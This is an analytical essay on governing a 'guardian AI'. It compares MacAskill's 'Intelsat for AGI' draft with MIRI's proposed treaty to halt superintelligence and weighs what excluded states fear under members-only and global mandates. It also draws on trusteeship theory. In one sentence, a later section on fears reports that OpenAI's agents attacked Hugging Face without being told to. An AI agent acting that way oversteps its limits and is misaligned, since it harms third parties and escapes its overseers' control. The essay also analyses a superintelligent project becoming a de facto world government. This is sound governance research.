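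The commitment may protect fewer countries than its wording suggests, because it appears in a list of benefits that the draft reserves for countries in good standing. On that reading, the project could break into a laboratory in a country that had lost its good standing, and the project's members decide which countries have lost it. A host state that has trained no large model and attacked no member meets both conditions for good standing. To deny it that standing, the members would have to claim that failing to stop a private group is "aggressive action". That would be a stretch, but no outside judge could overrule them, and on some of the counts above the United States could decide the matter alone.

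Members receive all the benefits of non-members in good standing, so the commitment protects them too. The list of major decisions includes reviewing a non-member's standing but not a member's. The project would therefore find it harder to act against a laboratory in a member state such as Germany than against one in a non-member such as Peru, although its aim covers both.

The conditions for good standing are also more like an alliance's than the project's stated aim would suggest. A country loses its standing by attacking members, but if it invades a neighbour outside the project, it keeps its profits, its access to AI and the promise of non-interference.

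The project could still offer some protection against the pathogen without entering anyone's territory. The draft counts the project's models as safe only if they cannot help anyone with catastrophic plans, such as making new biological weapons. This requirement would stop a group that relied on the project's own AI, but not one with a stolen or older model. The draft also lets countries train models below a set size without permission, and one of those might be capable enough to help make the pathogen.

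Drafters could make the promise more workable by adding the exception from the earlier example, for cases where a host government cannot or will not act. Someone outside the project would have to confirm the evidence first, because otherwise the members would again be deciding when their promise applied.

### Why the builders might end up governing

MacAskill wants such safeguards partly because he thinks the project could become far more powerful than its founders intended. A companion note, Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), sets out the argument. The obvious arrangement gives the project's governing board the final say over what principles the AGI follows. If the AGI then quickly led to superintelligence, the board might control a system that could automate almost the whole economy, disarm other countries without bloodshed and prevent anyone from building a rival. The project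 would then be a world government in practice, and other countries would regain power only if it chose to give it back.

The authors think only that nobody can rule this out. Progress might be slow, or competitors might soon catch up, and nobody knows how fast or how concentrated such a jump in capability would be. The possibility matters for a guardian AI because a coalition that owned a system this powerful could give it a narrow mandate and widen it the next day.

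The authors still prefer a coalition of democracies to a body of all countries. Their main practical reason is that the United States would not give up so much power and might build AGI alone instead. They also compare how many people each arrangement would represent. Going from one ruler to a hundred million represented people multiplies the number by a hundred million, while going from several hundred million to eight billion multiplies it by only about ten. They also cite a survey of 24 countries in which 64 per cent of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good system, compared with 31 per cent in the countries most likely to join.

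The comparison of numbers is a good argument against dictatorship but a weak one for leaving countries out. If what matters is the variety of moral views represented, 760 million people may supply most of it. Kenya's government worries instead about whether any participant could stop the project from acting against Kenya, and a more varied group of Americans, Britons and Germans does not help with that. The survey has a similar problem, because people's opinions about how their own country should be run are a poor guide to how its delegate would vote on a foreign laboratory.

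"Intelsat for AGI" proposes a temporary arrangement, which its draft treaty would replace within five years of the first AGI or by 2045, whichever comes sooner. This gives people time to design something better, perhaps with AI's help. But if the world-government scenario is right, the new negotiations would begin just after the project had become unbeatable. In the 1970s, the Americans needed Intelsat's other members because a worldwide telephone network had to connect their countries. It is hard to say what Kenya, or even Japan, could offer a government with its own superintelligence. The founders could leave the voting shares open to renegotiation but make the outsiders' basic rights, including the promise about sovereignty, permanent from the start.

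The authors do see why outsiders need such rights. Countries that expected a project to become a world government might steal its weights, cut corners on safety to catch up, or bomb its data centres. The authors therefore want non-members to have major benefits and "credible reassurances" that the project will leave them alone. The current reassurance is one line in a treaty that the founders can amend.

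### MIRI's alternative: stop everyone

MacAskill's project would eventually build superintelligence. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, argue that nobody yet knows how to do that safely and that even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction is unacceptable. Their treaty would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, while people go on using existing AI.

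MIRI's draft treaty defines superintelligence as an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Since nobody can tell beforehand which training run would produce one, the treaty limits the computation used to train a model. It bans runs above 10²⁴ operations and requires approval for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, with both American and Chinese inspectors on site. Smaller runs are unrestricted. MacAskill's draft lets any country train models with up to 10²⁷ operations without permission, a thousand times MIRI's absolute limit.

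To enforce this, governments would have 120 days to move every group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 processors (worth about $500,000 in 2025) into monitored data centres. With 16 H100s, a hidden team would need about a week to reach the lower limit and two years to reach the upper one. The treaty would also ban research that makes AI training more efficient, because such research would let people do more with fewer chips.

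The authors argue that the halt should include every country because a partial one would only change who builds superintelligence. They estimate that a Chinese company would catch up in about six months if the United States stopped alone, and that somebody else would probably catch up in a couple of years if both countries stopped.

An Executive Council would run the agreement, with the United States and China as its first members and others joining by negotiation. It would act only by consensus, and each member could also veto decisions of the Coalition Technical Body, the staff who set detailed rules and coordinate inspections. Countries outside the Council could join the agreement and suggest amendments, but the Council need not adopt them. Amendments take effect once the Council agrees, so while the United States and China are its only members, they could change another country's obligations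 without its consent.

The draft needs updating because it concentrates on training. In 2025 the authors saw no obvious sign that running existing models could bring superintelligence much closer. They warn that once a model can cause a catastrophe just by running, governments must also control its use, which is more intrusive. Models as good at hacking as Mythos now exist, so a version written today would probably have to cover some uses too.

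### What the agreement allows against states that do not join

Non-members would be worse off than under most arms-control treaties. Members may not sell them AI chips or the machines that make them unless the Technical Body makes an exception. Members also need its permission to sell non-members ordinary chips made with 28-nanometre or more advanced technology. The 28-nanometre technology dates from about 2011, and manufacturers still use it in cars, televisions and routers. The one concession to non-members is that they could rent monitored chips in member countries over the internet, but members could stop this as well.

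The treaty encourages but does not oblige members to help one another detect dangerous AI work in non-member countries. Under its article on "Protective Actions", any member with credible evidence that a government or private group is developing superintelligence, or is about to start, may act to stop it, whether or not the country involved has signed. The member may sabotage computers, seize chips or attack a data centre with military force.

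Except in emergencies, the article requires members to first try measures such as sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. Force must be necessary and proportionate, and members may not use it to take territory or change a government. The state that acts must explain publicly what it has targeted and when it will stop. The Executive Council reviews the action afterwards, but nobody has to approve it beforehand.

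The definition of the offence broadens this power, because the treaty presumes that unauthorised work above the limits aims at superintelligence. If Indonesia had not signed and an Indonesian university trained a weather model with 2 × 10²⁴ operations, the university could be treated as if it were trying to build superintelligence. A member state could ask the Technical Body to exempt such a project. The head of the Technical Body may also lower the limits immediately for thirty days if waiting would be dangerous, so a training run could start under the limit and be over it a week later.

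The draft treaty bases Protective Actions on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter. This basis is weak because training a model is not an armed attack. Members promise not to treat a proper Protective Action as aggression, but a treaty cannot remove the rights of a state that has not joined it. If Indonesia had not joined, for example, it would still be entitled to call the bombing of one of its universities an act of war.

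Leaving the agreement is almost as hard as staying out. A member must give twelve months' notice, and during that time it must hand over or destroy its larger groups of AI chips and its chipmaking equipment. After leaving, it can still face Protective Actions. The withdrawal terms draw on the case of North Korea, which left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite sanctions.

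These terms are severe for countries that had no part in writing them. The authors defend them by arguing that one superintelligence anywhere would threaten everyone, so a single exception would defeat the purpose. If they are right about the danger, the argument is strong. But a country that doubts the danger, or distrusts the two governments in charge, would have to accept the argument on their word.

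The treaty would not apply to the private group with the pathogen unless the group had also broken the limits on AI. The treaty's mandate covers the whole world but only one danger, so its controllers would have less reason to enter other countries than those of a general guardian, though they could do more once they had a reason.

### A veto that keeps the ban in place

Under MIRI's draft, training above the limit is already illegal, so if the United States and China disagree about loosening the rules, the rules stay as they are. Deadlock therefore usually favours safety. This is an advantage over the UN Charter, under which deadlock in the Security Council leaves an invader free to carry on.

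The exceptions include surprise inspections of suspicious sites, which need the Council's consensus. The draft does not require an accused member to stand aside, so China or the United States could block an inspection on its own territory, or stop the Council from finding it guilty of a violation or misuse of force. Deadlock could also slowly weaken the ban. Research cited in the paper suggests that, at past rates of progress, the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. If the research ban failed to stop that, a model trained at the limit after four years would be equivalent to one trained with 81 times as much computation at the start. Somebody would need to keep lowering the limit, but either government could reverse a reduction after thirty days.

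The draft partly makes up for the veto by letting the two countries check on each other without the Council's agreement. Their intelligence agencies keep working, the Technical Body must share all its information with both countries, and inspectors from both must approve every medium-sized training run. The draft also lets each country take Protective Actions against the other, such as sabotaging an illegal data centre, and commits the other not to retaliate.

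No American president would feel bound by that promise. The authors' own examples of force also cast doubt on it. They cite the Stuxnet computer attack on Iran's uranium centrifuges, the bombing of Iraq in 1998, and the Israeli and American strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. Neither Iran nor Iraq had nuclear weapons. In practice, the rule that any country may be a target would apply mostly to countries that could not hit back.

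### Control by allies and control by rivals

The founding states in MacAskill's proposal could start sooner because they already share secrets, do not expect to fight one another, and would not need China's consent. But because they trust one another, they may fail to restrain the strongest member. Before the access ban of June 2026, few of America's partners would have designed split keys to constrain Washington.

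The United States and China would check each other because neither trusts the other. Each would want its own inspectors in the other's data centres, and each has intelligence agencies that could find out whether it is being deceived. MIRI's draft also sets the same limits for them as for everyone else. In this respect it is fairer than the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which five countries kept their nuclear weapons and the others promised never to get any. But countries may keep the models they trained before the ban, so whoever was ahead when the treaty took effect would stay ahead. By most measures that would be American companies, followed by Chinese ones.

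If MacAskill's project cut off Pakistan's AI trade, Pakistan could buy from China, provided China had not joined. That option would limit how harshly the founders could treat outsiders. If the United States and China jointly cut Pakistan off, no other country could supply a comparable AI industry. A country that either of them wanted to protect might escape, since a veto by its protector would prevent the Council from calling for sanctions or force. That would help North Korea or Israel more than Bolivia. Even after a veto, a single member could act alone under the article on Protective Actions.

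Rivals can also reach agreements at other countries' expense, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty began as a joint American and Soviet project. Smaller countries would have more influence if the council included some of them, and MIRI's draft would allow the council to expand. But the draft leaves the choice of new members to negotiation, so the new members would likely be states with large armies or a place in the chip supply chain.

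### What the US–China dialogue has produced

So far the two rivals have agreed to talk. After President Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington in September 2026, both governments announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) sets the two official texts side by side. The White House called the talks the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and said the next exchange would be by November, while the Chinese government called them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and said it would be in November.

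The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" as a name for AI in general, so the American name for the talks does not mean that they are about superintelligence in MIRI's sense. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said that both leaders had agreed to use the term, but the Chinese text did not.

According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said on 10 November that the planned dialogue should prevent misunderstandings between the two systems. He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in command of the technology. He also warned against illusions about their differences. The newspaper noted that Trump had been reluctant in September to add new guardrails.

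Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Xi called for closer coordination to prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control, and Trump spoke of widening cooperation on AI, farm products and energy, according to *Доналд Тръмп*, a report in the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa. They agreed to draw up an action plan for relations between their countries. At the same summit, Trump said the United States opposed global regulation that could control AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) lists new American restrictions on AI chips among the strains on the relationship.

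It is unclear whether the AI exchange promised for November took place. The leaders' next chance to discuss AI is the G20 summit in Miami in December, where they are expected to meet, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Neither government has announced any limit on its own AI, any right to inspect the other's, or any joint policy towards other countries.

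MIRI's team did not expect the two governments to sign its treaty immediately, and Scher and colleagues sketch a staged path to it. First, the two leaders issue a joint declaration that includes a promise not to be the first to use AI for cyber attacks on power grids, hospitals or elections. Next, the governments set up secure channels, make yearly confidential disclosures about their most consequential systems, and warn each other before major training runs. Limits come only after that. The September agreement matches only one of these steps, the setting up of a channel.

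The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963 and first limited their long-range missiles in 1972. Nine years would be a long wait for limits on AI. Advance notice of large training runs would be an easy way for the United States and China to shorten it, because neither government would have to stop anything or let in an inspector.

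## What excluded states fear under each mandate

Governments with little or no say over the arrangements described so far have complained about different things, partly because the arrangements promised to protect different people. The table groups the cases by mandate, with the members-only ones first. No government has adopted the two draft treaties at the end, so those rows list fears that the drafters expected or that the text gives grounds for.

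| Case | Whom it protects | Who decides | Where it can act | What outsiders feared | Reassurance on offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NATO | Members | Members, by consensus | Anywhere, in response to an attack on a member; later also Yugoslavia and Libya | Russia: an alliance on its border acting as world policeman | A joint council without a veto; statements of defensive purpose |
| American missile shields | The United States, sometimes allies | The US government | Against missiles in flight; under the 2025 order, also before launch | Moscow and Beijing: losing the power to retaliate | The ABM Treaty until 2002; Reagan's offer to share |
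| Project Glasswing | Partners first, then anyone who installs the repairs | Anthropic, subject to US orders | Partners' software and open-source projects | US allies: losing access overnight | Restored access; published levels of access |
| Amodei's coalition | Members | Each member government | Members' territory, plus chip controls on adversaries | China: exclusion from AI governance | Membership for states that meet the standards; narrow deals with adversaries |
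| United Nations | Every state | The Security Council, with five vetoes | Wherever the Council finds a threat to the peace | Smaller states: five powers exempt from enforcement | Elected seats; debates that nobody can veto |
| Baruch Plan | Every state | An international authority and majority votes | Every dangerous atomic plant | Soviet Union: an American monopoly and a hostile majority | A promise that the United States would give up its bombs at a later stage |
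| Intelsat for AGI | Everyone, in principle | Nine founders, with 52 per cent of shares for the United States | Anywhere, within limits on violating sovereignty | A project that grows into a world government | Shares, profits and a promise of non-interference |
| MIRI's draft treaty | Everyone, against superintelligence only | The United States and China, by consensus | Anywhere, by force if necessary | Attack under rules they never accepted | Rented chips; limits on the use of force |

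The controllers could withdraw most of what the last column lists, as the United States did when it left the ABM Treaty.

### Fears under a members-only mandate

The simplest fear outsiders may have is that nobody will protect them. The access ban of June 2026 made several European governments outsiders. Allies arrived unsettled at a G7 summit days later, according to Euronews' *Western fears over Trump's AI ‘kill switch’ become reality at G7* (2026). Interfax-Ukraine (2026) reported that Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, told a Berlin conference that engineers across Europe had come to work and found the door locked, without a vote or a warning. The lesson he drew was that somebody else could switch off the technology on which the economy runs.

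American officials saw no conflict with their allies' interests. LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access* quotes a post ending "America First. Always." in which the Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, listed "international partners and allies" among those whose security came first.

The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe* describes a disagreement among European researchers about what to do. Konrad Rieck of TU Berlin wanted Europe to build and run its own capable models. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute thought Europe could not compete with models like Mythos and should secure access through contracts, backed by data centre investments and credible trade threats. States outside a guardian coalition would likewise have to choose between building a rival guardian and bargaining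 for a place in the coalition. Few could afford to build one, since even Europe lacks the large data centres and the power stations to supply them.

A state that relies on its weapons to deter the coalition's members would also fear losing that deterrent, as it would if they built a missile shield. This is a serious worry for China, Russia and North Korea, but hardly one for Kenya.

Weaker states have more reason to fear coercion by coalition members that the guardian protects from retaliation. Suppose a member and an excluded neighbour both claim a fishing ground. Until now the member has been cautious because the neighbour's hackers could shut down its ports. Once a guardian protects the ports, the member sends patrol boats and the neighbour gives way. The guardian has never acted outside the member's networks, so better enforcement of its mandate would not have helped the neighbour.

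### Fears under a global mandate

Under a global mandate, excluded states fear intrusion rather than neglect. Even the great powers feared intrusion when they were drafting the UN Charter. In January 1945 President Roosevelt worried that a quarrel with Mexico could come before a Security Council in which the United States had no vote on the outcome, according to *The San Francisco Conference and the Evitable UN Vetoes* (2024), a law journal article. France at first meant to decline a permanent seat but changed its mind after its leaders accepted that other countries would have vetoes. One of its diplomats cabled Paris that a veto might stop the Council "from meddling unduly in affairs which are our own", a protection that states without a veto did not have.

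Outsiders also have to worry about who defines the danger. On 22 May 1945 the smaller countries gave the conference's sponsors 23 questions about the veto. Question 19 asked who would decide whether a matter was "procedural", and therefore free of the veto. The sponsors answered that this decision would itself be subject to the veto. A guardian's mandate would similarly raise the question of who decides what counts as a "catastrophe". Suppose a West African government releases gene-edited mosquitoes to wipe out malaria, and the coalition's biologists think the edited gene could spread and destroy other species. The coalition could judge the release a catastrophe in the making, and the guardian would follow that judgment even though the government would consider the release a public health measure.

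Excluded states also fear that enforcement will spare the states that control the guardian. In 1945, TIME reported that Mexico's Alfonso García Robles had compared the veto to "a system of order in the forest" that restrained only the mice. Yet most small states resisted the veto less than this suggests. *Discussions at UNCIO*, a newspaper report from that May, inferred from the questions small states had not asked that they would let the five great powers block coercion even when one of the five was the accused aggressor. Herbert Evatt, their most persistent spokesman, accepted a veto over the use of force because the great powers would do the fighting, but he objected to "a veto on a talking match", meaning a veto over discussion.

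The Soviet delegation wanted a veto over whether the Council could even discuss a dispute. Stalin gave way on 6 June, after an American envoy raised it with him in Moscow. The founders of a guardian could make a similar concession. A controlling state could keep a veto over the guardian entering its laboratories, but not over it publishing a warning about them. Outsiders still could not stop the danger, but they could close their borders and start making vaccines.

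### Fears that the wording does not remove

Under either mandate, a guardian that can enter a laboratory's computers can also enter a finance ministry's, so Kenya's government would have to consider what the coalition might do after an election, a war or a change to the mandate's text. It would also have to consider that one member might use a copy of the weights on its own, that thieves might steal a copy, or that the guardian might malfunction. A guardian that attacked a target without being told to, as OpenAI's agents did with Hugging Face, could harm people in any country, whatever its mandate.

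### What an intrusion tells an outsider

The mandate affects what outsiders can learn from the guardian's behaviour. Suppose, using invented numbers, that Kenya's government thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the coalition is hostile, meaning that it would use the guardian for its own advantage. A hostile coalition would have an 80 per cent chance of breaking into Kenyan computers in a given year. For a benign coalition with a members-only guardian, the chance would be 2 per cent, since it might do so by mistake. For a benign coalition with a global guardian, it would be 50 per cent, because stopping dangerous laboratories in Kenya is part of the guardian's job.

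Suppose that of 1,000 such coalitions, 100 are hostile and 900 benign, and that 80 of the hostile ones intrude under either mandate. Under a members-only mandate, 18 benign ones also intrude, so a Kenyan official who detects an intrusion should put the chance that the coalition is hostile at 80 in 98, or about 82 per cent. Under a global mandate, 450 benign ones intrude, and the chance falls to 80 in 530, or about 15 per cent. Hostile intrusions are harder to recognise under a global mandate because benign guardians also intrude in their ordinary work.

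Kenya also learns more from a quiet year under the narrow mandate. Its estimate of the chance that the coalition is hostile falls from 10 per cent to about 2 per cent under a members-only mandate and to about 4 per cent under a global one. But if the probabilities are right, the estimate averaged over intrusions and quiet years is 10 per cent under both mandates. The narrow mandate therefore helps Kenya tell hostile coalitions from benign ones but does not make Kenya less suspicious on average.

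The result depends on the assumptions, which the following table changes one at a time.

| Assumption changed | Estimate after an intrusion, members-only | Estimate after an intrusion, global |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82% | 15% |
| A benign members-only coalition sometimes breaks its own rules for a good cause (0.2 instead of 0.02) | 31% | 15% |
| Dangerous laboratories are rare, so a benign global guardian seldom intrudes (0.1 instead of 0.5) | 82% | 47% |
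| A hostile coalition holds back for now (0.05 instead of 0.8) | 22% | 1% |
| Kenya starts with a 50 per cent suspicion | 98% | 62% |

The second row describes NATO's problem after Kosovo, when outsiders could no longer treat a breach as near-proof of hostility. The third row suggests that a global guardian with very little to do would be almost as easy to judge as a members-only one.

The fourth row shows the most serious weakness in the case for a narrow mandate. A hostile coalition would know that a breach would reveal its hostility, and might comply until it wanted something badly enough. Under a members-only mandate, a year without a breach would then lower Kenya's estimate only from 10 to 9.7 per cent. Secrecy has a similar effect. If Kenya notices only one intrusion in ten, a detected intrusion still raises its estimate to 82 per cent, but a year without a detection lowers it only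 to 9.3 per cent.

The model also leaves out the harm intrusions do. A global guardian would intrude in 530 of the 1,000 imagined cases and a members-only one in 98, so Kenya would face more than five times as many intrusions under the global mandate, though it would find each one less alarming. The model ignores coercion by states the guardian protects as well, since the neighbour in the fishing dispute would never detect an intrusion.

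Inspections could recover much of the information that a global mandate hides. Suppose that after every intrusion, inspectors whom Kenya trusts check whether the laboratory was dangerous. They confirm the danger in 90 per cent of a benign coalition's intrusions and in 10 per cent of a hostile one's. Kenya's estimate of the probability that the coalition is hostile falls to about 2 per cent after a confirmed intrusion and rises to about 62 per cent after an unconfirmed one. A hostile coalition could evade this check by entering only buildings that do contain dangerous work and copying other files while it is there.

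A coalition's choice of mandate might be evidence of its intentions. Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, showed that states can reassure one another with costly signals if trustworthy states will take bigger risks for the sake of cooperation than untrustworthy ones. Under a narrow mandate, a hostile coalition would lose its cover for aggression, while a benign one would mainly lose the chance to help outsiders, so accepting such a mandate should count somewhat in a coalition's favour. *Signaling under the Security Dilemma*, a laboratory test of Kydd's model, found strong support for the direction of the effects he predicted. But if the coalition can easily amend the mandate, accepting it is a weak signal.

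### Why promises may not reassure

Everything in the inference model depends on Kenya not knowing what the coalition wants, but outsiders may have reason to be afraid even if they do know. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon argued that because war is costly, there should always be a bargain that both sides prefer to fighting. He gave two main reasons why reasonable governments might still fail to reach it. They may have private information about their strength or resolve and an incentive to misrepresent it, or they may face a commitment problem, in which a side cannot bind itself to keep the bargain later.

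Suppose a coalition and an outsider both claim a gas field that yields 100 a year. Both value each year's income at nine-tenths of the previous year's, which makes the field worth 1,000. Today the outsider has an even chance of winning a war that would cost it 50, so fighting is worth 500 − 50 = 450 to it. Next year the coalition's guardian will cut its chance of winning to one in ten. Fighting will then be worth 100 − 50 = 50, and the coalition will need to offer it only 5 a year to keep the peace. Even if the coalition gave it all of this year's 100, peace would be worth only 100 + 0.9 × 50 = 145 to the outsider, less than the 450 it expects from attacking now.

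Both sides would prefer a deal in which the coalition kept sharing the field evenly, because both would avoid the losses of a war. But next year the coalition would have a strong reason to break that deal, and nobody could stop it. Neither government in the example is wicked or misinformed. In Fearon's words, the declining state "fears the peace it will have to accept", even if it does not fear an attack.

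Fearon gives the example of Finland, which in 1939 refused to give the Soviet Union tiny islands that Stalin wanted for the defence of Leningrad. One of the main reasons was that the Finns could not trust him not to use the islands to press for more. The refusal led to war. A coalition that asked excluded states to install a guardian's sensors in their laboratories could meet the same resistance, even if every use it had announced were harmless. Powell (2006) argues that Fearon's different commitment problems share one mechanism, a large and rapid shift in power. A guardian could cause such a shift under either mandate.

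In the example, the danger is smaller if war would cost the outsider more than 400, because the outsider would then accept the bad peace. Few states would therefore openly attack a nuclear-armed coalition over a guardian. But sabotage costs much less than war. *Superintelligence Strategy*, a proposal for deterrence between AI powers, expects states to threaten to sabotage a rival's AI project before it gives the rival a decisive advantage. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, a LessWrong essay, applies Fearon's argument to a state about to build superintelligence and finds a significant risk of war beforehand.

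A global guardian would also have a commitment problem whenever it made demands. In *Damned If They Do, Damned If They Don't*, Pauly (2024) uses the bargaining over Iran's nuclear programme to argue that even severe, credible threats can fail if the target does not believe that complying will spare it. A government told to open a secret laboratory would want assurance that the coalition would not use the inspection as an excuse for another demand. If it expected punishment either way, it would refuse the inspection.

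One remedy Fearon suggests is for the rising state to transfer some of its new strength. In the old European balance of power, a state that gained territory was expected to let its rivals gain some too. A coalition could do the same by giving excluded states decryption keys, off switches or a share of the computing power. Unlike a promise, these would still limit the coalition after it had grown strong, provided it could not replace the hardware.

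### Why a global mandate might reassure more

A global mandate gives outsiders a reason to preserve the guardian, because it protects them too. In the gas field example, suppose the guardian would also protect the outsider's people from next year, and that this protection is worth 34 a year to them. An attack now would destroy the guardian for good, but by next year the guardian would be too well defended to destroy. The protection adds 0.9 × 340 = 306 to the outsider's value of peace, raising it from 145 to 451. That is just above the 450 it would get from fighting, so the outsider now prefers to wait, even though nobody has become more trustworthy.

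This works only if the coalition cannot use the protection as leverage. If it could tell the outsider to give up its last 5 a year or lose its pandemic warnings, the protection would become another means of coercion. Stopping a pathogen at its source is safer in this respect than sending warnings or vaccine designs, which the coalition could withhold.

Small states' choice in 1945 is the best historical evidence for the argument. Senator Connally told them that the United States "could make an alliance with Great Britain and Russia and be done with it". They could accept a global mandate controlled by five powers, or watch three of those powers form an alliance without them. The committee approved the veto by 30 votes to 2, with 15 abstentions. *San Francisco Conference*, a commentary published in The Nation at the time, described the small states as choosing between formal prestige and "substantial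 security", and reported that they chose security. But the vote took place under a threat, and nearly a third of the delegations abstained, so it shows that small states preferred unequal protection to none, but not that this protection reassured them.

Powerful states may also trust a coalition more if it works through a body that includes its critics. Thompson (2006), in *Coercion Through IOs*, argues that when a state coerces another through a neutral institution, meaning one whose members have varied and representative preferences, foreign leaders and their publics learn something about the coercing state's intentions. They learned more from the Security Council's approval of the Kuwait war in 1990 than they could have from an American statement, because Moscow could have blocked the approval. A global guardian would gain this advantage only if states that disagreed with the coalition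 took part in its decisions. Nine friendly governments could not gain it just by writing "for all humanity" into the mandate.

Outsiders would also gain less from a global mandate than it first appears, because a members-only guardian might already have to stop the airborne pathogen in the earlier example at its source. The extra protection would come in cases like the mosquito-borne pathogen. For a tropical country with few hospitals, that protection could far outweigh the risk of intrusion. It would matter much less to China, which can itself look for laboratories making such pathogens and would care more about what else the guardian was looking at.

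## Whether a global mandate under partial control is coherent

Under a global mandate with partial control, a guardian AI would be promised as protection for everyone, but only some states would decide what it did. Calling this incoherent could mean that the promise contradicts itself, that nobody could carry it out without the consent of the states it reaches, that the controlling states would not keep it, or that states without a say have no reason to accept it. The promise does not contradict itself, and a guardian could carry out much of it without that consent. Whether the controlling states would keep it and whether the other states should accept it are harder questions, especially when the danger is inside a controlling state.

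### Power held for somebody else

When a parent leaves money in trust for a child, the trustee has a duty to manage it in the child's interests but does not take orders from the child, and nobody finds this contradictory. A few states could likewise control a guardian AI for the benefit of all.

Careless drafting can still produce a contradiction. A guardian told to stop every catastrophe and never to enter a state without permission has conflicting instructions when a state where it needs to act refuses entry. The "Intelsat for AGI" draft has this fault. Giving each controller a veto creates a different problem. "Protect everyone, unless a controller objects" is a consistent mandate, but it is narrower than "protect everyone", and a coalition that advertised the broader one would be misleading people.

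"Sovereigns as Trustees of Humanity" (Benvenisti 2013, *AJIL Symposium*) applies the idea of trusteeship to states and gives three reasons why a government owes something to foreigners. Peoples cannot govern their own lives if decisions taken abroad shape them. All individuals have equal moral worth, so a government must be able to justify treating foreigners differently. And the earth belongs to everybody, so a state that keeps part of it for itself owes everyone else an explanation. On this view, governments may still put their own citizens first, but they must take foreigners' interests into account, give a voice to those whom their policies affect, and accommodate them when this requires no sacrifice. In a catastrophe they may have to make some sacrifice. These duties hold whether or not other states do the same.

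In the example of the mosquito-borne pathogen, which threatens only the host state and its neighbours, the controlling governments would therefore have to pass on a warning and perhaps take some risk to stop the release. But they could not cite Benvenisti to justify breaking into the laboratory, because he insists that trusteeship limits powerful states and does not license them to intervene. His reason is that too many colonial governments claimed to act for humanity.

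*Fiduciaries of humanity* (Criddle and Fox-Decent 2016) treats a state as a fiduciary for its people. A fiduciary is someone the law trusts with power over another person's interests, who must use it loyally and carefully. On this theory, a state has sovereign authority because it is responsible for respecting, protecting and fulfilling its people's human rights. A government that bred a pathogen to use on its own population would therefore have a weak claim to be left alone, but that would not make its neighbours the new trustees. Fox-Decent and Criddle (2018) combine the fiduciary test with a prohibition on unilateralism, and treat the two together as the internal morality of international law. If nine friendly governments appointed themselves guardians of everyone else, they would probably believe they passed the fiduciary test, while everyone else would probably see a breach of the prohibition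 on unilateralism.

The International Court of Justice used the phrase "trustees of humanity" in a 2025 advisory opinion on climate change. Benvenisti (2026) argues in *Trustees of Humanity* that the opinion supports his theory, because the Court rejected a purely domestic view of states' responsibilities. But the Court was discussing fairness between generations, and people not yet born are even less able than an excluded state to take a trustee to court.

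### Who would play the court

A trustee's duty has value because the law enforces it. The beneficiary can demand accounts and sue. The trustee may not decide matters in which he has a personal stake, such as selling trust property to himself. A court he does not control can reverse his decisions, make him pay out of his own pocket, or replace him. A charity has no particular beneficiary who could sue, so in England and many countries with similar law the attorney general can sue instead. *The Paradoxes of Sovereigns as Trustees of Humanity* (Benvenisti, 2015) quotes John Locke, who thought that legislatures likewise hold power in trust for certain ends, and that the people can remove them if they betray that trust.

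International trusteeship has existed without most of this machinery. After the First World War the League of Nations handed former German and Ottoman territories to the victors as a "sacred trust of civilisation". South Africa received South West Africa, now Namibia, and later extended apartheid to it. Ethiopia and Liberia sued, but in 1966 the International Court of Justice split seven to seven, and its president's casting vote decided that neither country had a legal interest in how South Africa treated the inhabitants. The inhabitants did have an interest, but only states can bring cases before the Court. In 1971 the Court advised that South Africa's presence was illegal, but South Africa stayed until 1990.

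The treaty for a guardian could avoid the mistake of 1966 by letting any state sue, including those outside the coalition. It is less clear which court would hear the case. The Security Council would be unsuitable because several controllers would probably sit on it. The International Court of Justice can hear a case only if the defendant consents, and its advisory opinions are not binding. Judges in the controlling states can be independent, but they tend to defer to their governments on national security. That leaves a new tribunal whose jurisdiction the controllers accept in advance.

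A tribunal could award compensation, but it could not take a guardian away from a group of nuclear-armed states. The closest it could come to removing a trustee would be to hold one of the keys needed to decrypt the guardian's weights and withhold it after a serious abuse. This would work only if no member kept a complete copy of the weights.

### Making preventive force accountable

A guardian would have to act before harm occurred, usually before a court could hear the case. *The Preventive Use of Force* (2004), by the philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane, proposes a way to hold states accountable for that kind of action. A state that wanted to use force against a danger that was not yet imminent would first sign a contract with a diverse group of other states. It would present its evidence to the Security Council and agree to an impartial investigation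 afterwards. If the investigation found the evidence false or the force excessive, the state would face penalties. If it found the action justified, the states that had opposed it would face penalties instead. If the Council blocked the action, the state could take its case to a coalition of democracies, which would have its own checks.

Two proposals in the notes deal with powerful states. An intervening state might refuse to pay compensation, so it could deposit the money beforehand, as was done in the 1981 settlement of the Iranian hostage crisis. A permanent member might veto the findings, so the Security Council could agree in advance to treat votes on them as procedural, which would exempt them from the veto.

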